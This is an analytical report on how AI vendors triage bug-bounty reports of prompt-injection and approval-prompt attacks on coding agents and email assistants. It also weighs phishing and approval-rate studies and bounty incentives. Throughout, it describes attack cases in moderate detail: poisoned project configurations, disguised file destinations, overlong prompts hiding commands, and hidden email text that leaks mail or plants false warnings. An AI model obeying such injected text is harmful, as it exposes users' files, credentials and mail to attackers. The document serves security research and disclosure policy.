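Google declined Utevsky's report in the same spring that it fixed Antigravity in response to a report from Wiz. The reports covered different tools, and Utevsky's attack used a command that the user approved rather than the agent's built-in editing feature, so Google may have seen a real difference between them. In both cases, though, what happened was not what the user had approved.

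Cursor's response is the easiest to misread because the company refused the report but accepted that the underlying flaw existed. It called the report a duplicate of an earlier one.

Anthropic's triager cited an exclusion for disguised files and similar shortcuts that get around approval prompts. Anthropic's bounty policy of 7 May 2026 contains no such exclusion, so the triager may have relied on another version. Utevsky read the exclusion as covering shortcuts that developers set up for themselves, but thought both readings were defensible. A few weeks after the rejection, Claude Code began to show the real destination of such a copy. By his account, it was then the only one of the six tools to do so, but for some sensitive files outside the project, the warning appeared only in the wording of a secondary option.

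### Trust that covers future changes

The reports so far concern prompts about a single action. In February 2026, the security company Mindgard reported a problem with folder trust. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes how someone can change the configuration files in a folder that a user has already trusted. The next time she opens the folder, the agent runs the new commands without asking her again.

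Mindgard reported this to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all three closed the reports. Anthropic marked the Claude Code report Informative, OpenAI marked the Codex report Informational with the lowest priority, and Google marked the Gemini CLI report Won't Fix because the behaviour was intended. None disputed that the attack worked. Anthropic replied that trusting a project includes trusting what its contributors add later, and that developers should catch malicious changes through ordinary code review.

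OpenAI also objected on practical grounds that users might tire of approval prompts and stop reading them if the agent showed one after every change. It added that developers use several tools at once, so one edit could produce several prompts if each tool checked for changes independently.

Mindgard accepts that overlapping prompts are a real problem, but argues that most users would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week because the relevant settings stay the same for months once a team has set up a project. It also reports that Codex already computes a digital fingerprint of a project's configuration, which OpenAI could use to detect changes.

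Mindgard's reply is stronger if these settings rarely change, but Mindgard gives no measurements of how often they do. Suppose a developer works on ten projects with three agents, and each agent asks her separately to approve changes. If each project's settings change twice a year, she sees 60 extra prompts a year, or about one a week. If they change every week, she sees 1,560, and OpenAI's concern looks much more serious. A vendor could reduce the number of prompts by asking only about changes that let the agent run something new.

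The training company Immersive Labs reported a similar problem to Anthropic and published the reply in August. According to its *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026), Anthropic wrote that when a user trusts a folder, that trust covers content she adds later, including other branches (parallel versions of the project). Anthropic compared this to Microsoft's code editor VS Code, which does not ask users to trust a folder again after its contents change.

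That comparison is accurate for folder trust but omits the settings for MCP servers, the helper programs that connect the agent to outside tools. Mindgard quotes VS Code's documentation as requiring fresh confirmation when someone changes these settings. Both Mindgard and Immersive Labs demonstrated their attacks with such settings. Cursor had a similar flaw in 2025 and, by Mindgard's account, patched it 13 days after disclosure. So there is precedent for asking the user again about changes that can run code, even in an editor that otherwise lets trust persist.

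### What the user agrees to when she trusts a folder

In *TrustFall*, which Adversa AI published on 7 May 2026, Utevsky reports that a malicious project can start a program of the attacker's choice as soon as the developer accepts the trust dialog. The attack worked in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line tool and GitHub's Copilot CLI, and in all four the default answer was to trust the folder.

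Gemini CLI's dialog listed the helper programs by name, and Cursor's warned about them in general terms. The dialogs in Claude Code and Copilot CLI did not mention them. An earlier version of Claude Code had warned that a project could run code through helper programs and had let users trust the folder with those programs switched off. Anthropic removed both the warning and the option in version 2.1.

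Anthropic declined the report because it considers trusting a folder to be consent to the project's full configuration. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may treat trust this way, and objects only that the dialog does not show users what they are accepting.

Anthropic does treat flaws that take effect before the user gives approval as vulnerabilities. Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes ways for a project to run code before the user had answered the trust dialog. Anthropic had patched them by 16 December 2025.

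Amazon, by contrast, classed a flaw of this kind as a vulnerability and fixed it. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), a security bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, covers a flaw in Amazon Q that let a malicious project run commands automatically. The attack, in the bulletin's words, "requires the user to trust the workspace when prompted". According to The Hacker News (2026), Wiz had found that users got no separate chance to refuse the helper programs, and the fix gave them one. Utevsky asked Anthropic for a similar change.

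The strictest version of Anthropic's rule is also hard to apply to automated servers that build and test code. Claude Code can run there unattended, so the trust dialog never appears. Utevsky showed that a change proposed by an outsider could then start a program on the server. Whoever set up the server agreed to run the agent, but nobody agreed to trust that change.

### The 2025 reports on approval prompts

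In August 2025, the security company Checkmarx reported to Anthropic that an attacker could plant text that made Claude Code's approval prompt so long that the dangerous command scrolled out of view. Checkmarx's *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop* quotes Anthropic's answer that "Users are responsible for carefully reviewing all permission prompts", which includes scrolling up to read the whole text. Anthropic closed the reports as Informative and asked to hear about any attack that ran without the user's consent.

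Checkmarx disagreed but called Anthropic's explanations "consistent and clear". Researchers can predict from the policy that a report will fail if the demonstration includes a click on "Yes".

Microsoft received a related report about Copilot Chat, its coding assistant in VS Code, on 15 October 2025 and closed it without a fix on 4 November. Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* reproduces the reply, in which Microsoft said that the attack needed "multiple non-default user actions", did not work reliably and triggered warnings, and that it assumes users review the code they choose to trust.

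Microsoft had a better case than Anthropic here. Checkmarx showed that planted formatting could change how the approval prompt looked, but only after the user had answered it, and Checkmarx acknowledged that this added no risk in the case it tested. Microsoft still passed the finding to its engineers so they could consider making the behaviour clearer to users.

### The argument from consent

A coding agent is useful because it can change files and run programs. The developer is better placed than the vendor to decide which of those actions to allow, because she knows more about her project and what she wants done. If she trusts a folder and approves an edit, the agent has done what she told it to do. Developers already accept a similar arrangement when they download and run a stranger's code, and few would blame their code editor if that code turned out to be malicious.

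Consent also gives triagers a clear boundary. Without one, a vendor might have to treat each of the unlimited number of harmful commands a user could approve as a separate flaw. Anthropic has applied this boundary fairly consistently, accepting reports of attacks that take effect before the user consents and rejecting those that take effect afterward. VentureBeat identifies the same reasoning in Anthropic's responses to other reports in 2026.

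Wiz replies that consent requires accurate information. If the prompt names a harmless project file but the agent changes the file that controls remote access to the computer, the user has not agreed to that change. Wiz calls such consent "formally present but substantively empty".

The reply is particularly strong in Wiz's Claude Code test, because the agent had identified the file as sensitive in its written reasoning. The user needed that information, but the prompt left it out. Showing the real destination would not have required more prompts, so OpenAI's worry about prompt fatigue doesn't apply to this fix, though it does apply to Mindgard's.

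The later approval prompt would serve no security purpose if trusting a folder were enough reason to reject a report. Anthropic could argue that the user should not have trusted a malicious project, but it also relies on the approval prompt when it rejects reports. Its reply to Wiz cited both the user's decision to trust the folder and the decision to approve the action. Its argument is strongest when each decision gives the user a fair chance to stop the attack.

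### Ignored warnings, missing facts and late questions

The word "approved" covers several situations, and the argument from consent is much stronger in some than in others:

| Situation | Example | What the user agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| She ignores a true warning | Gemini CLI names the programs that a project will start, and she accepts without reading | The action that the agent takes |
| She sees incomplete information | Claude Code's prompt names a harmless file and omits the real destination | A different, safer action |
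| The agent asks only after acting | Windsurf shows "Accept" and "Reject" once it has changed the file | At most, keeping a change that has already done harm |

A vendor can reasonably refuse to pay a bounty when a user ignores an accurate warning, though it might still want to know if most users ignore that warning. When the agent asks for approval only after acting, the user's answer doesn't affect whether the flaw is a vulnerability. A late prompt lets the user undo the agent's edit, but the attacker may already have used the access that the edit granted.

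Most of the disputes are about incomplete information, and some of the reports are stronger than others. In Wiz's test, the prompt left out the fact that mattered, so even a careful user could not have found it there. In Checkmarx's test, the prompt included the dangerous command, but far above the visible part of the window. Anthropic can fairly say that a user who scrolled up would have seen it. But the attacker made the text long to hide the command, and Checkmarx reports that the trick worked on every developer it tested.

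The trust dialog in Mindgard's case may have been accurate when the user answered it, but she could not have reviewed a file that did not exist yet. Her consent depends on whether the dialog told her that her answer would cover future changes. Mindgard says it did not. A vendor that means trust to be permanent could at least say so in the dialog.

CVSS version 4.0 counts accepting a prompt as Active interaction, but that does not settle these questions. OSV's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) lists Amazon's version of the disguised-file flaw at 8.5, with Passive interaction, which is reasonable because Amazon Q asked the user only after making the change. But The Hacker News reports that Amazon's other flaw, which requires the user to accept a trust dialog, is also scored as Passive. The scorer may have reasoned that a user who trusts a folder does not knowingly agree to run the attacker's commands.

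### Whether anyone was paid

None of the researchers mentions receiving a bounty for these findings, even from the vendors that fixed the flaws. Amazon thanked Wiz publicly, and Cursor and Amazon listed their flaws in the public vulnerability catalogue, but a company can do both without paying. The reports that vendors closed as Informative, Informational or Won't Fix probably earned nothing.

On 4 August 2026, Anthropic paid an undisclosed amount for a Claude Code flaw that did not depend on a misleading approval. Sood reports in *Claude Code Sandbox Escape on macOS* that commands Claude Code ran without asking could plant settings in a neighbouring project. Anthropic rated the flaw High. The user had already trusted both folders, so folder trust alone does not disqualify a report. The flaw seems to have qualified because trusting one project did not give its code permission to alter another.

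Even a report that Anthropic wants may earn little. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic says it is working on a broad fix for ways to bypass Claude Code's prompt for running commands, and will probably close new reports as duplicates if that fix covers them. It may also pay a discretionary $100 for a report that leads it to document a risk, which can happen when it regards the reported behaviour as intended.

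### When a model approves the action

The most important change in late 2026 was to Claude Code itself, not to the bounty rules. In August, Anthropic still told users in the Claude Code documentation, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." By late November, Anthropic described "auto mode" as the normal starting mode for sessions in the terminal and in VS Code. In this mode, a second AI model (a classifier) reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Users can still choose a manual mode in which Claude Code asks for their approval. Anthropic also documents a separate approval prompt for helper programs that a project defines, although some sessions skip it.

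If auto mode's classifier lets a harmful action through, Anthropic can no longer say that the user approved it, but it may still reject the report. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes an attack on auto mode that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to Anthropic. The company told him that the behaviour was working as designed. He paraphrased it as saying that auto mode is a convenience that relies on a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

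An attack can therefore fall outside the threat model because a person approved the action, or because the model that approves actions in a person's place was never meant to be reliable. Anthropic's May policy held users responsible for the results of an older mode that accepts file edits automatically, because they had switched it on. That reason is harder to apply to auto mode, since a user who keeps the default settings has not switched anything on.

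## Should a required human action lower the reward?

Vendors have a reason to pay less for attacks that need the victim to act, because victims don't always act and the attacks fail more often. But Microsoft, Google and OpenAI cite no measurements in their bounty rules of how much more often these attacks fail. Researchers have measured how people respond to phishing emails, browser warnings and the approval prompts of coding agents. The response rates differ so widely that a single discount for "user interaction" is hard to defend.

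### How often people click

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. The company sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails in that time. The employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails, and in 4.14% of cases they did something dangerous, such as entering a password on the fake site. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a similar exercise with 19,789 staff of a Californian hospital system, who received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months.

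Two other studies tested emails that a language model had personalised for each recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) was a field trial with 7,741 staff of a German university. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) had 101 participants.

| Study | Email | Share who clicked |
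|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues | Generic, with no warning above it | About 10% |
| Lain and colleagues | Generic, with a short warning above it | About 4% |
| Ho and colleagues | Least effective of ten (an Outlook password notice) | 1.8% |
| Ho and colleagues | Most effective of ten (a change to holiday policy) | 30.8% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, written by a model | 3.7% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Personalised by a model | 10.0% |
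| Czybik and colleagues | Personalised by a researcher | 24.2% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Control email | 12% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Personalised by a model | 54% |

The 54% figure is the least certain. Each of the four groups had about 25 people, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 35% to 73%.

How often people click depends heavily on the wording of the email. In *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, Dameff (2025) concluded from the hospital data that "whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate". An attacker will use the wording that works best, so a triager who calls a click "unlikely" should say which wording they are assuming.

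These rates apply best to attacks in which a click on a link completes the theft. Even then, the victim of an AI attack sees the link in her assistant's answer rather than in a stranger's email, which could make her more willing to click. Unlike in real attacks, the hospital and the university both let the test emails past their spam filters, which raised the number of people who saw them. But the university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the number who clicked.

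The 4.14% rate of dangerous actions is the closer comparison for an attack that needs the user to believe a false warning and act on it. It suggests that most people who click also take the next step, though the company's records overstate this. Three of the eight emails carried attachments, and the company could not detect someone who opened an attachment and then stopped.

A click rate also covers only the last stage of an attack on an assistant:

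success rate = share of recipients whose assistant reads the email × share of those assistants that obey it × share of those users who then act

If half the recipients ask for a summary, half of their assistants follow the attacker's instructions, and a fifth of those users then take the required action, the attack succeeds against 5% of recipients. A zero-click attack removes only the need for that last action, so it would succeed against 25%.

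### How often people approve

Approval prompts seem to stop far fewer attacks than requiring a click does. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates alone are weak evidence that prompts fail to stop attacks, because most prompts concern safe commands. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, users could reject every dangerous one and still approve 97% of all prompts.

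A better test is to plant a dangerous command and measure how often people reject it. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

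The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at her own computer. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for what. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with automatic checks, and a low score for humans supported its argument. But the test was easy in one respect, because the prompt showed the dangerous command. In the attack that Wiz reported, the prompt named a harmless file, so careful reading would not have helped.

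Developers' own accounts are consistent with the low score. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, of whom 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files and 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%). The sample was not representative and the answers are self-reports, so the survey is better evidence that the habit is common than of its exact frequency. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

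People do heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 study of more than 25 million browser warnings, found that users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. These rates are a poor guide to approval prompts, because a browser shows a malware warning when it has detected a threat, while a coding agent may request approval for dozens of ordinary commands in an afternoon.

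At the hospital, requiring a click stopped between 69% and 98% of attempts, depending on the email. In Anthropic's test, requiring an approval stopped 14%. Yet Microsoft's severity table has one row for "one or more clicks", and version 4.0 of CVSS puts accepting a prompt in the same category as other deliberate acts. If vendors lowered rewards only because the attack might fail, they would lower them much less for flaws that need an approval than for flaws that need a click. Instead, they have rejected several reports of flaws that need an approval while fixing flaws that needed a click. The probability of failure doesn't justify that difference, although the argument from consent might.

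### Many unlikely victims or a few certain ones

A low success rate matters less if the attacker can try many people. The expected number of victims is the number of people the attack reaches multiplied by its success rate. Suppose an attack that needs a click succeeds 5% of the time, roughly the average in the 15-month company study, and a zero-click attack always succeeds:

| Attack | People reached | Success rate | Expected victims |
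|---|---|---|---|
| One-click | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| Zero-click, limited to an unusual configuration | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Zero-click, with no such limit | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 |
| One-click, blocked after the first 1,000 emails | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |

If every victim loses the same amount, the first attack does five times as much harm as the second. A severity scale would normally rank the second higher. CVSS 3.1, for example, scores a data theft a point lower if it needs user interaction, and its formula does not include how many people an attacker can reach. That is reasonable for an administrator deciding how urgently to patch one server, but less suitable for a vendor whose assistant reads mail for millions of people.

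The discount is right when two attacks have the same reach, because the one that needs no click is worse. In the third row, it is worse by a factor of 20. A severity grade misleads only when people use it to compare attacks with very different reach.

A vendor could reply that anyone can already send a phishing email to 10,000 people without finding a flaw in an assistant. This is a good objection to counting all 500 victims against the flaw. If an ordinary phishing email would have fooled 4% of the recipients, the flaw adds only 100 victims. The objection is weaker for data theft, because someone who clicks an ordinary phishing link usually has to type in a password as well, while a click is enough if an assistant has already put their private mail in the link.

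How much a required click hinders an attacker depends on whom he targets. An attacker who wants the mail of one particular finance director would much prefer a zero-click attack, because a single email with a 5% success rate will probably fail. If he kept trying and the attempts were independent, he would have a better than even chance after 14 emails. But people differ in how readily they click, so repeated attempts on one person help less than that. In the 15-month study, 32% of employees clicked at least once in eight emails, compared with the 37% expected if every employee had clicked independently at the average rate. An attacker who needs any one of a company's 50 employees to click has an easier task, with a 92% chance on the first round if they decide independently.

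Attackers once had to choose between sending many emails and tailoring each one. The researcher in the German trial spent seven minutes writing each email by hand, so 10,000 would take almost 1,200 hours. The model's emails cost about $0.03 each, or $300 for 10,000, and got more than twice the click rate of generic emails.

*Detection* works against large campaigns. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign targeted 100 people in a company of 1,000, 8 to 25 of them would report it, the first probably within five minutes. In the example above, if a defender blocks the one-click attack before it reaches 2,000 people, it does less harm than the limited zero-click attack.

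That estimate assumes employees see the suspicious email. Someone who reads only her assistant's summary may have only an odd answer to report, and if the attacker has hidden the text, opening the email won't reveal it. A zero-click theft can be even harder to notice, so it may continue longer and eventually reach more than 100 people.

### Whether there is anything to fix

A second reason not to pay is that attackers can word a lie in endless ways, so blocking one version achieves little. Google has made a similar argument about jailbreaks.

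Vendors pay for reports of zero-click injections, even though attackers can reword those endlessly too. They can do this because a fix doesn't have to recognise every wording. Stolen data has to leave the product somehow, for example in an image address or a link, and the vendor can close that route. The vendor can't block a lie that persuades a user to ring a fraudster in the same way, because the last step happens on the user's telephone. The argument that endless rewording justifies a lower reward therefore applies fairly well to false warnings, but hardly at all to links that carry private data.

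Even when an attack produces a false warning, the vendor may be able to fix the flaw that lets the attacker's text in. For example, if an assistant reads characters that its user cannot see, hidden text could make it send mail to a stranger, build a malicious link or invent a message from the bank. Removing such characters would stop all three attacks, so a researcher who demonstrates the false bank message has found the same fixable flaw as one who demonstrates the mail to a stranger.

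An attacker can still put the text in plain view, as Capitella did, but then a suspicious user who opens the email will find it. A partial repair like this may be well worth making, although a vendor could fairly pay less for a report that leads to one than for a report that lets it eliminate an attack.

### What a vendor controls

Vendors can't make their users careful, and the evidence on training suggests that employers can't do much to make them careful either. At the hospital, Ho and colleagues found that trained staff clicked on simulated phishing only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. In the 15-month study, employees the company sent to a voluntary training page after a mistake did worse than the control group, with 3,593 clicks compared to 3,087.

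The vendor controls what its users see when they decide whether to act. Lain and colleagues found that a one-sentence warning above a suspicious email cut clicks by about two-thirds, and that a longer warning with reasons did not do significantly better. Design can matter a lot in browser warnings about a site's security certificate. According to Bitdefender's *Users more aware of browser security warnings, study finds*, users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings and a third of Firefox's. Google later tested a redesign of the Chrome warning, and the share of users who heeded it rose by nearly 30 percentage points.

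Approval prompts have plenty of room for similar improvement. A prompt that reads only "Allow this action?" leaves the user "essentially guessing", according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Many prompts show the command but not what it will do to the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and attributes 31 of them partly to uninformative prompts. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, the user had told the agent to stop asking for approval. The paper covers only incidents, so these counts don't show how often an uninformative prompt leads to harm.

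Developers seem to use their judgement when an agent gives them something to judge. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, those who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve four risky types of action, including destructive commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Attention probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a different one.

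More approval prompts would not help. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents for relying so heavily on the user's approval, because tired users are more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much. A vendor can fairly blame the user if its agent rarely interrupts her and tells her accurately what will happen. If the agent asks her a hundred times a day in terms she can't interpret, her poor judgement is partly a result of the agent's design.

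### Cheap reports and missing proof

Making an assistant print something false, such as a fake warning, takes little skill. A researcher can produce a dozen examples in an afternoon, have a model write the reports, and send them to several vendors. The triager can confirm that the warning appeared, but not that anyone would believe it, because the only "victim" was the researcher.

Better proof would be hard for researchers to provide. To estimate a success rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, a researcher would need to test the attack on about 450 people. Bounty rules forbid researchers from deceiving real users, and the large phishing studies were possible only because employers ran them on their own staff.

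The best reply is that the researcher shouldn't have to prove the human step. She can show what the product did, which a triager can check in the usual way. The vendor can then estimate how people will respond, using usage records that she lacks or, if it has none, published rates. To decide whether a display is misleading, the triager can apply a standard like the Chromium project's "reasonable and prudent" user without running an experiment.

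This does not answer the complaint about cost, because someone still has to read the reports, and a vendor that receives too many may handle the serious ones late. The vendor could require each report to identify a weakness in the product, not just a false answer, or it could pay a small fixed sum for this class of finding. Either would discourage people from submitting a dozen examples found in an afternoon, without rejecting a report just because the attack ends with a human action.

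### The assistant's authority

The most distinctive argument for paying is that the product makes the lie more believable. Users are suspicious of a stranger's email about a locked bank account, but the same claim in a summary seems to come from a tool they chose and asked for help.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. In it, 303 people each completed three realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, using an AI agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. When the only protection was a notice at the start, 8.6% spotted anything unusual. When a dialog interrupted them if the agent's output looked suspicious, 25% did. The improvement was smaller on the email task, from 9.3% to 15%, perhaps because checking the agent's work took more effort. Some participants took the warnings as a sign that the system was looking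 after them.

The low rates suggest that people seldom scrutinise an agent they have given a task. Li and colleagues measured whether people noticed a problem, not whether they obeyed, so the rates don't show how many would act on a false bank warning. The comparison between warnings is also uncertain because the paper gives group sizes of 101, 103 and 99 in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another.

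Most importantly, the experiment had no group that saw the same deceptions without an agent. To measure borrowed authority, researchers would have to show one group a false warning in an email and another group the same warning in an assistant's summary, then compare how many people in each group called the number. Neither Li and colleagues nor the phishing researchers made that comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

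A search engine presents a fraudulent page as someone else's, but an AI assistant may restate an attacker's claim as its own. The user then loses clues, such as a strange sender or clumsy wording, that might have warned her. This difference is a reason to treat the two products differently, even though a sceptical vendor could argue that every trusted product lends some credibility to what it displays and that nobody expects a search company to pay a bounty for each fraudulent page in its results. An assistant would lend the claim much less authority if it wrote "this email claims that your account is locked" and named the sender.

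### When everyone else is responsible

The vendor can change the product. If it excludes these reports, it classifies the flaw as the user's mistake, and it is not obvious who else will deal with it. The user never saw the attacker's text. Her employer bought the assistant but can't change how the model reads email. Neither of them can find the attacker.

Vendors can reasonably object that they can refuse a bounty and still accept responsibility. Microsoft and Google both take reports of misleading output through other channels. A company may well prefer that its model-quality staff handle false answers, since a security team can do little to make a model less susceptible to false input.

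That answer is good enough if someone in the other channel investigates the report, can order a repair and tells the researcher what happened. It does not help with the many AI vendors that have no channel for reporting flaws. The gap in responsibility is a reason to assign every such report to someone, and only indirectly a reason to pay for it.

### Fixing, grading and paying

Much of the disagreement persists because vendors and researchers argue about three decisions as if they were one.

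Whether to fix the flaw depends on the effort and money the repair would take, any damage it would do to useful features, and how much harm it would prevent across all users. It does not depend on who was at fault, so Anthropic could reject Wiz's report about disguised files and still warn users about such files without contradicting itself.

A flaw's severity grade determines how soon engineers look at it. A useful grade would separately record the loss to one victim, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the number of people an attacker can reach. A single word such as "Important" combines the first two and usually leaves out the third.

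Whether to pay, and how much, depends on whether money will bring the vendor information it would not otherwise get. A report of a serious flaw may earn nothing because someone else reported the flaw first, as when Cursor closed Adversa AI's report as a duplicate. A vendor may also pay for a report that leads to no repair. Anthropic, for example, may pay when a report prompts it to document a risk.

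Basing rewards on the success rate alone would produce strange amounts. In early 2026 Microsoft offered $8,000 for a zero-click theft by prompt injection and $4,000 for the one-click version. If it had scaled the $8,000 by the success rate, an attack that works on 5% of people would earn $400, and one that needs an approval would earn about $6,900 at the rate in Anthropic's test. The $4,000 is therefore more than this method would give for a typical click and less than it would give for a typical approval. But a reward also has to make finding and reporting the flaw worth a skilled person's time, and few researchers would do that for $400, since it takes about as much work whether or not the last step is a click.

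The three decisions can come out differently for reports that look alike:

| What the researcher shows | Fix it? | How severe? | Pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes an assistant put private mail into a link | Yes, by removing the hidden text and blocking the link | High for each victim, somewhat lower because of the click | Yes |
| Hidden text puts a false bank warning into a summary | Yes, by removing the hidden text | Depends on how many people it can reach and how many would act | Reasonable for the first report of the weakness |
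| Visible text puts the same warning into a summary | Perhaps, by naming the sender in the summary | Similar, though users can discover the trick more easily | Hard to justify for each new wording |
| A user approves a harmful action that a clear, accurate prompt described | Perhaps, if many users do the same | Could still be high if approval is habitual | Reasonable to refuse |

In the second and third rows, the user may lose the same amount of money in the same way. The case for paying the researcher is stronger in the second row because the researcher has reported a defect that the vendor can fix.

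## How the classifications affect what researchers report

A rule that halves the reward for a one-click attack, or pays nothing for a false warning, could lead researchers to concentrate on zero-click attacks, develop a finding until it fits a paid category, publish what a vendor has rejected, sell it to someone else, or stop reporting flaws that need a human action. Nobody has published measurements of these effects for such flaws. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of bug hunters and from changes to rewards for other kinds of flaw.

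### What bug hunters say

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, first asked 56 hunters to list everything that affected their work, and condensed the answers to 54 factors. Another 159 hunters then rated each factor's importance, and the team interviewed 24 hunters. It converted the ratings into "worth" scores, which give the chance that a hunter puts one factor above another:

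chance that A ranks above B = worth of A / (worth of A + worth of B)

Scope matters most to hunters choosing a programme, with a worth of 0.156, compared with 0.120 for the expected reward and 0.006 for the company's country, which ranks last. These values imply that a hunter would put scope above reward about 57% of the time, so its lead is modest. Scope includes the types of flaw that a programme accepts, so it covers a rule against "unlikely user actions". But the interviewees who explained their preference mostly wanted more products to test, so the ranking is weak evidence of how hunters would respond to the exclusion of one type of flaw.

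Bug hunters ranked slow or missing replies as their biggest challenge, followed by disappointing decisions, such as a lowered severity, and then unclear scope. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees recalled disagreeing with a programme's evaluation of a bug. Hunters and programmes can easily disagree over undefined words like "extensive" and "unlikely".

Akgul and colleagues began collecting answers in 2019, well before companies sold AI assistants that read email. They also recruited active hunters, many through recent public bug reports, so they largely missed people who had already given up. Those people could best explain why researchers stop reporting.

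### What happened when Google raised its rewards

The best evidence on how payment affects reporting comes from Google, which roughly tripled the top rewards in its main bounty programme in July 2024. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the flaws that researchers reported in the 18 months before the increase with those reported in the six months after. Their data covered 957 flaws from 487 researchers. Most of the team worked at Google, and outsiders cannot check the internal records it used.

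The team calculated an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid:

| Flaws | Per month before | Per month after | Change in average reward | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | +177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or Critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
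| Reports that reviewers marked as exceptional | 1.5 | 4.7 | +157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

After Google raised the posted maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010, reports of those flaws increased by three a month from almost none. The elasticity was 7.24, but the interval is wide, from 2.20 to 32.44, because there were so few reports.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the monthly number of flaws jumped when the change was made. For the most sensitive products, they found a jump of 2.3 flaws a month, which chance would be unlikely to produce (p = 0.028). For all flaws together, the estimated jump of ten a month could easily have been chance. There was no significant increase in two other Google programmes that kept their reward tables, including the abuse programme, which handled AI reports at the time.

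An earlier study by Sridhar and Ng, which used more than 3,800 monthly records from HackerOne programmes, also found that higher rewards had only a weak effect on the number of reports. Google's results suggest that rewards have a larger effect on the most demanding work. Higher rewards did not bring in more new researchers each month, but a few of those who came were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that many participants come across bugs while using a product for something else, and that higher rewards hardly affect them. Someone who notices a strange warning in her own email summary is probably in that group.

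These figures give only a rough idea of how a lower reward for flaws that need a click affects reporting. If researchers respond to a cut as they do to a rise, halving a reward would reduce reports by about 10% at the overall elasticity and by about 67% at the elasticity for exceptional reports. The overall elasticity is nearly useless for estimating the effect of an exclusion, which cuts the reward to zero, because a straight-line projection gives 21% fewer reports and a constant-elasticity curve gives none. Google's data cannot show which is closer, because Google raised its rewards.

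The curl project, which maintains a widely used data transfer tool, stopped paying bounties in early 2026 but still accepts reports. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes no fall in their number. This is weak evidence that money doesn't matter, because AI tools were increasing the number of reports at the same time, and the people sending them may also have changed. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) reports that curl's maintainer had acknowledged that lower rewards deter some highly skilled researchers.

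### Zero-click attacks and longer chains

Google's 2024 change to its rewards is indirect evidence that higher rewards would shift researchers towards zero-click attacks. The share of flaws in its two most important groups of products rose, while the share in the third group, where Google had raised rewards less, fell by about half. Established researchers found more of the valuable flaws than before, so at least some of them seem to have redirected their effort. Microsoft's zero-click bonus gives researchers a similar reason to redirect theirs. In spring 2026 Google raised its top reward for a zero-click attack on its Pixel phones from $1 million to $1.5 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. These offers show what the companies want, but neither has published how the mix of reports changed after making them.

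Three of the bug hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed looked mainly at the rewards for low- and medium-severity flaws, because they thought they were unlikely to find anything more serious. If a company pays less for flaws that need a user to click, hunters like these may move to another company's programme.

A researcher can also hold back the finding and look for a more serious consequence, for example by showing that the weakness behind a false warning also lets the assistant leak mail. The rise in exceptional reports at Google suggests that researchers put in extra work when it earns them more. The vendor could benefit from learning how far the flaw extends, but the extra weeks delay the repair.

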